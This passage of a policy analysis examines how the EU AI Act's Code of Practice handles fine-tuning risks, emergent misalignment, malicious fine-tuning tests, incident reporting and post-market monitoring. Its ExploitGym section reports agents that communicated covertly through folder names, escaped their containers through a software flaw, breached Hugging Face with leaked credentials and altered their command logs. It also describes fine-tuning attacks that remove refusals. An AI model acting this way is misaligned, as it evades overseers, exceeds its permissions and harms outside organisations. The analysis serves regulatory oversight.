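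Deliberate attacks are also hard to spot, because attackers can disguise harmful training data as innocent. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent caught 56.2 percent of the attacks, including some that had evaded both content filters and safety tests, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate jobs. It still struggled to detect data that contains nothing harmful but subtly weakens a model's safeguards.

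If a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year and 100 are malicious, the auditor would, at those rates, catch 56 attacks and miss 44. It would also flag 99 honest customers, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That is accurate enough for choosing which jobs a person should review, but not for banning customers automatically, and certainly not for assuming that no attacks get through.

### Emergent misalignment

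Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

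Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code therefore seems to matter less than what it implies about the assistant that wrote it.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found it after reinforcement learning as well as supervised training, and reported that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Providers could offer this corrective training as part of their service.

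It is less clear how often ordinary customers would cause this. In these experiments the training data was usually bad throughout, whereas most customers check at least some of theirs. The rate also varied a lot between models, and strange answers in a chat are weak evidence that an agent would act on them. But a firm could easily upload years of its own code without noticing the security flaws in it, and a filter for hate and violence would not flag them.

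### OpenAI's worst-case test

A provider can also test fine-tuning by trying to make its model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because anyone could then fine-tune the model without checks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking exercises.

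OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High", the danger level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in either biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that they could not, even with the company's own training methods. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below High in both fields.

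The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues found that it might add a little. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. The open-weight models compared included versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI disclosed that it had not acted on the other 11, and few developers make such disclosures.

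The comparison with other open models can miss gradual increases. If five releases in a row each add 3 points to the best available score, every developer can call its own contribution marginal, even though the best score has risen by 15 points. A fixed danger level such as High doesn't have this problem.

Wallace and colleagues offered their approach as guidance for future open-weight models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still provides for tests of this kind when the company plans to release a model's weights. It is unclear how many later open-weight releases, from OpenAI or anyone else, have had a comparable test.

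The method could also work for closed models. Before letting customers fine-tune a model, the provider could fine-tune it for harm once, without any screening. The result would be a rough upper limit on what a customer could achieve, since few customers have better data or skills than the provider. But the gpt-oss study was mainly about whether training could add dangerous abilities. If a closed model already has them and only its refusals prevent misuse, an attacker only needs to remove the refusals, so the provider has to test how easily fine-tuning does that.

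### The one-third rule in numbers

Under the Commission's guidelines, the software firm would become a model provider itself only if its tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare this with a customer's job:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

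Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters, so each training token takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, or 6 for each parameter. The largest supervised job in the table below uses a 1-gigabyte training file, a limit Google Cloud set for its Gemini 2.5 models. A file of that size holds roughly 250 million tokens of English text. The other jobs are invented. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, because the model also has to write the answers it learns from.

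| Customer's job | Tokens processed | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 150,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 19 million times |
| 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 30 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 93,000 times |
| Reinforcement: 1,000 tasks, 16 answers of 5,000 tokens each, ten rounds | 800 million | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2,600 times |
| A full 1-gigabyte file, ten passes | 2.5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 1,100 times |

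A customer would have to train on about 2.8 trillion tokens, or some 11,000 full files, to reach the threshold. These figures probably overstate the compute for most jobs, since training an adapter takes less compute than training the whole model. A different model size would change the figures, but every ordinary customer would still be far below the threshold.

The rule makes some sense for new abilities, because teaching a model a lot usually takes a lot of training. But it is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its safeguards. Training on the ten examples that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo took even less compute than the smallest job in the table.

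The software firm therefore has no duties under Articles 53 or 55 for its tuned model, however the tuning changed what the model refuses to do. It may have duties for its product, for example if the product is high-risk. The model provider still has to assess the systemic risks of its own model. The Code's glossary counts fine-tuned versions as part of that model but does not specify whether this covers versions made for customers. There is a good argument that it covers versions the provider itself trains, hosts and charges for. Recital (e) of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues weighs somewhat against this reading, because it treats "downstream modifiers" as separate parties with whom the provider should cooperate.

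### Fine-tuning attacks in the Code

The Code mentions fine-tuning most directly in its rules on safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, and gives "fine-tuning attacks" and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) as examples. The provider must take its release strategy into account, so one that sells fine-tuning needs safeguards that survive it, or other protection such as filters on the tuned model's inputs and outputs. A provider that sells only plain API access faces less risk from fine-tuning attacks, unless someone steals the weights.

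Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's case for release depends on one of those safeguards, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including under fine-tuning attacks. The provider must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, how people could get around it or disable it, and whether it is likely to become less effective.

The provider of a closed model with a fine-tuning service could test its whole defence by running an attack through the service its customers use, with the usual screening on. It could then repeat the attack without the screening to find out how much the defence depends on it. If the screening stops 56 percent of attacks and every attack that gets through removes the model's refusals, the refusals offer no protection against the other 44 percent.

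Neither provision clearly covers the most common case, in which an honest customer weakens a model by accident, because that customer isn't attacking it. Appendix 3.2 doesn't clearly cover it either, since its matching rule concerns integrations and fine-tuning changes the model itself. A purposive reading supports covering this case, because a model that refuses less is just as useful to a criminal if the customer weakened it by accident. The Code's list of risk sources offers less support, since its entry on guardrails concerns their "adversarial removal". A provider that tested only deliberate attacks could therefore fairly argue that it had followed the text.

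### Whether the provider should test typical modifications

The main argument for requiring such tests is that the provider is well placed to run them. It runs the training, holds both versions of the model and already tests each result for harmful content. Testing whether the model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, before and after fine-tuning, would add one more automated step. The software firm couldn't do this well, and under the one-third rule it doesn't have to.

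Typical modifications are also easier to predict than typical products. Google Cloud lists classification, summarisation, answering questions about a text, and chat as the main uses of tuning. Before offering a new model to customers, a provider could tune one version for each use and run its systemic risk tests on all four. If the chat version refused 70 percent of dangerous requests and the original model refused 98 percent, the provider would know it had to restore the refusals after each tuning job or filter the outputs.

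However, four examples may not represent thousands of customers. If scores change with the random seed, the provider might need several versions of each kind, and running a full set of agent tests on every one would be expensive. Williams and colleagues doubt that providers can predict and analyse every risky modification, which is a reason to test a sample of them rather than none.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection, because Microsoft's description shows that software can test a tuned model in the customer's private workspace and keep only the pass-or-fail result. A hospital could therefore have its model tested without letting the provider's staff read its training examples. However, the provider learns little this way about why models fail.

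Providers might also respond to a new duty by closing their services, and customers could then tune open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody checks the result. OpenAI's closure isn't evidence that providers are doing this, since OpenAI gave no regulatory reason in its notices to customers. Still, the risk is a good argument for keeping the duty light. A provider could run a short refusal test on every job and reserve the expensive agent tests for a few typical modifications of each new model and for any job flagged by the short test or an auditing tool.

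## Monitoring integrations after release

Even a provider that tests typical modifications and a good range of setups will miss some of what customers build. The start-up with the batteries, for example, appears eight months after release, when the tests are finished. The Code relies on monitoring for such cases. The provider tracks how people use its model, reports serious incidents to the AI Office, and reconsiders its case for accepting the risk when the facts change.

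### The loop in the Code

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate post-market monitoring" to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods, such as collecting feedback from users, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory must consider the list but can choose among the methods. However, it must monitor the model inside any AI system that it provides or deploys itself.

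Measure 9.1 also requires the provider to review material such as media and police reports for information about serious incidents, and to make it easier for downstream providers, downstream modifiers and users to report them, for instance by telling them about its reporting channels. But the Code does not require any of these groups to report incidents, so the software firm behind the refund agent has no duty under it to do so.

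The deadline for telling the AI Office under Measure 9.3 depends on the type of harm. A provider has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines also apply if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

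The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of these deadlines clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but no concrete harm follows. Such an event can still lead to an updated Model Report, because Measure 7.6 lists near misses among the possible reasons for an update.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include new tools, a material change in how AI systems integrate the model, and a serious incident with a similar model. The update requires a new full risk assessment. The Code sets no fixed deadline for this work, but requires it within "a reasonable amount of time" after the signatory learns of the problem. The signatory must then normally give the AI Office the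 update within five business days of the update's approval.

If a provider's own deliberate change to its model triggers an update, the provider must finish the assessment and the update before it puts the change on the market. Adding a built-in web browser to its API leaves the weights the same, but Measure 7.6 treats access to additional tools as a change in the model's affordances, so the rule probably applies. If a customer connects its own browser instead, the rule doesn't apply, and the provider has to do the assessment and update afterwards. The rule also depends on the provider's own judgment, because a change doesn't trigger an update if the provider's reasons for accepting the risk still hold.

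### One new integration, with dates

The following invented timeline shows how the loop would apply to the battery-trading start-up. The model is among its provider's most capable, and the provider keeps the weights closed.

| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider releases the model | Full assessment beforehand, Model Report by this date |
| 1 September 2027 | Six months have passed | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
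| 1 November 2027 | The start-up's agents begin trading | No update yet, because the provider doesn't know |
| 22 November 2027 | The provider's analyst finds the start-up on a public forum | Update if the discovery undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| 3 December 2027 | The agents all sell at once, destroying a transformer and cutting off a town | Report once the provider knows or reasonably suspects its model's involvement |
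| 6 December 2027 | The start-up tells the provider | Initial report by 8 December |
| 5 January 2028 | The investigation continues | Intermediate report, if the initial one went in on 8 December |
| 14 January 2028 | The provider approves its updated Model Report | Access for the AI Office by 21 January |
| 20 January 2028 | The incident is resolved | Final report by 20 March |

The provider's best chance to prevent the blackout came on 22 November. It could have limited how many copies the start-up ran at once while testing a group of them in a simulated market. Measure 4.2 requires a provider to take appropriate measures as soon as it can reasonably foresee that a risk will become unacceptable, so if the danger was already clear, the provider should not have waited for the assessment to finish.

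The two-day deadline applies here because the transformer was destroyed. If the power had returned after two hours with no lasting damage, the provider could have argued that the disruption was not irreversible. It might then have had 15 days, or no deadline if nobody suffered serious harm.

Good monitoring can also bring a reporting deadline forward. A provider that had known about the start-up since November might reasonably suspect a connection as soon as it read about the blackout on 3 December, and would then have to report by 5 December, while one that had never heard of the start-up would have until 8 December. The duty to review media reports reduces the advantage of not knowing, but doesn't remove it.

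### What a provider can see through each channel

The analyst found the start-up because the company had described its product in public. What the provider can learn from its own records depends on how the customer gets the model.

| Channel | What the provider can usually see | What it can do about a dangerous use |
|---|---|---|
| Its own products | Whole sessions, including tools, permissions and approvals | Change the product or block the user |
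| Its API, with logs | Text and tool requests, but not what the customer's software does with them | Filter requests or block the customer |
| Its API, without data retention | Requests as they arrive, with little to examine later | Filter requests or block the customer |
| Resale through a cloud platform | What the platform's contract lets it see, which may be very little | Ask the platform to act, or update the model |
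| Downloaded weights | Download counts and whatever people publish | Warn users and release a safer version |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) shows the difference between the first two channels. Anthropic could follow work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. On its API, it analysed tool calls individually because it could not reliably reconstruct how they fitted together in customers' agents. It had Claude classify nearly a million of these calls. About half were for software engineering. About 80 percent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

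A model estimated these figures from limited text, and some of the riskiest-looking calls may have come from tests. The figures are still useful for choosing reference integrations, since they indicate what most agents do. They are much less useful for finding the battery traders, because the danger comes from hundreds of copies selling together, and each of the start-up's tool calls would look like an ordinary sale of electricity.

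Misuse reports describe selected cases in more depth. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. Three months later it described the espionage campaign, which also used Claude Code. Monitoring therefore catches serious misuse, but these reports can't show how much it misses, because a company can only describe the cases it has found. Both cases also involved Anthropic's own product, where the company has the most visibility.

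When another company resells a model, the developer may not be able to see even popular uses of it. Amazon, for example, says that the developers of models on its Bedrock platform cannot see customers' prompts or the models' replies. A developer could ask the platform for summaries, such as the number of customers whose agents run code. Measure 3.5 does not oblige the platform to provide these summaries, so the developer would need to require them in its contract with the platform.

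### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost track of its agents inside its own test environment, where a provider should have its clearest view of them. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in isolated containers and could install software packages through Artifactory, a storage service they all shared.

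The agents used Artifactory as a message board by hiding messages in folder names. They then exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

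OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigate at the company for six days on behalf of METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

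The investigation had limits. It covered only part of the period in which agents had misbehaved, and the researchers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say the report marks any removals important to their conclusions.

No customer was involved. OpenAI chose the tools, permissions, number of agents and computing budget, so its test setup was also an integration. It was more dangerous than most products because it ran tens of thousands of agents with shared access to one service and with reduced safeguards. A provider that assesses only its customers' integrations would miss this setup. The Code gives some reason to include it, since Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's Framework to take account of the models the signatory is developing and using as well as those it sells.

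The incident also shows how monitoring can fail. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, but the cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

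OpenAI argues that the system-level safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June had already partly served that purpose, and the people who received it misjudged its importance. A provider also can't assume that its logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, that agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The faked commands they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones.

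Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The records would help outsiders check a company's account, provided the agents couldn't alter them.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents of this kind. During tests, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Office's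 requests to providers concerned security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The Act's scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Commission wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The procedure for an investigation is already in place, because a regulation on evaluating models and on proceedings that may lead to fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's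 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act any research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release, which strengthens the argument.

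But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, took part in the attack alongside the research prototype, and one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in early July, testing it then was hardly research "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version it tested, which had reduced safeguards, but that reply is weak because the Code's glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

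Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could argue that Article 55 didn't yet apply to the prototype, because its duties begin only when a model goes on the market. The Code, which both companies have signed, extends risk management to development before release, but it is voluntary and can't add to the Act's duties.

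Academic work on the exemption is of limited help to the Commission. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers can come under the Act when they publish models or code on platforms such as GitHub, but OpenAI had not published its prototype. The exemption therefore seems fairly likely to cover the prototype and much less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

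LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the duty to report incidents under US state AI laws, and California's suit relies on older laws instead.

### Whether monitoring can replace testing in advance

The argument for relying on monitoring is that some uses and failures are too rare or too new for any test to catch. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of a million. A provider that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If customers run 100 million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times on the first day, and even imperfect monitoring may catch some of those cases. Monitoring also reveals products that tests missed because nobody had imagined them.

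On the same figures, customers have already had at least 100 harmful results by the time the provider understands the problem. That may be tolerable if an agent deletes the wrong calendar entry and the owner can restore it. But a single success in getting help with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, so a provider can't rely on learning from the first one. Monitoring is also weaker on channels with fewer logs, and a capable attacker can move to one.

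Microsoft's privacy objection to monitoring is strong for customers such as hospitals, and a provider that stores every customer's text also becomes an attractive target for thieves. But Measure 3.5 suggests privacy-preserving analysis of logs and metadata, and several of its other methods don't involve customers' text at all. A provider could count how many customers have agents that send payments or control machines, and it wouldn't need to keep the content of any request.

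Counts like these can miss the most dangerous uses, because a request to order a harmless drug and a request to order a lethal dose may look the same in the metadata. If a customer doesn't want the provider to keep its data, it might be better for the customer to do the monitoring. A hospital, for example, would keep its own logs, describe its agent's tools and permissions to the provider, and agree by contract to report serious incidents. This would cover honest customers fairly well, but criminals would not report themselves, so the provider would still need automatic filters that check requests as they arrive.

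A provider with closed weights can also combine the two approaches by releasing a model gradually, which Measure 5.1 gives as an example of a safeguard. The provider could start with a thousand vetted customers, limit the number of copies each can run, and relax the limits as monitoring produces evidence. Monitoring these customers' products would cautiously extend the tests, but the provider would still have to complete its full assessment before giving the first customer access.

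Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies if monitoring reveals a danger. The tests before release therefore have to cover far more of what people might do with the model, and the safety margin has to be wider.
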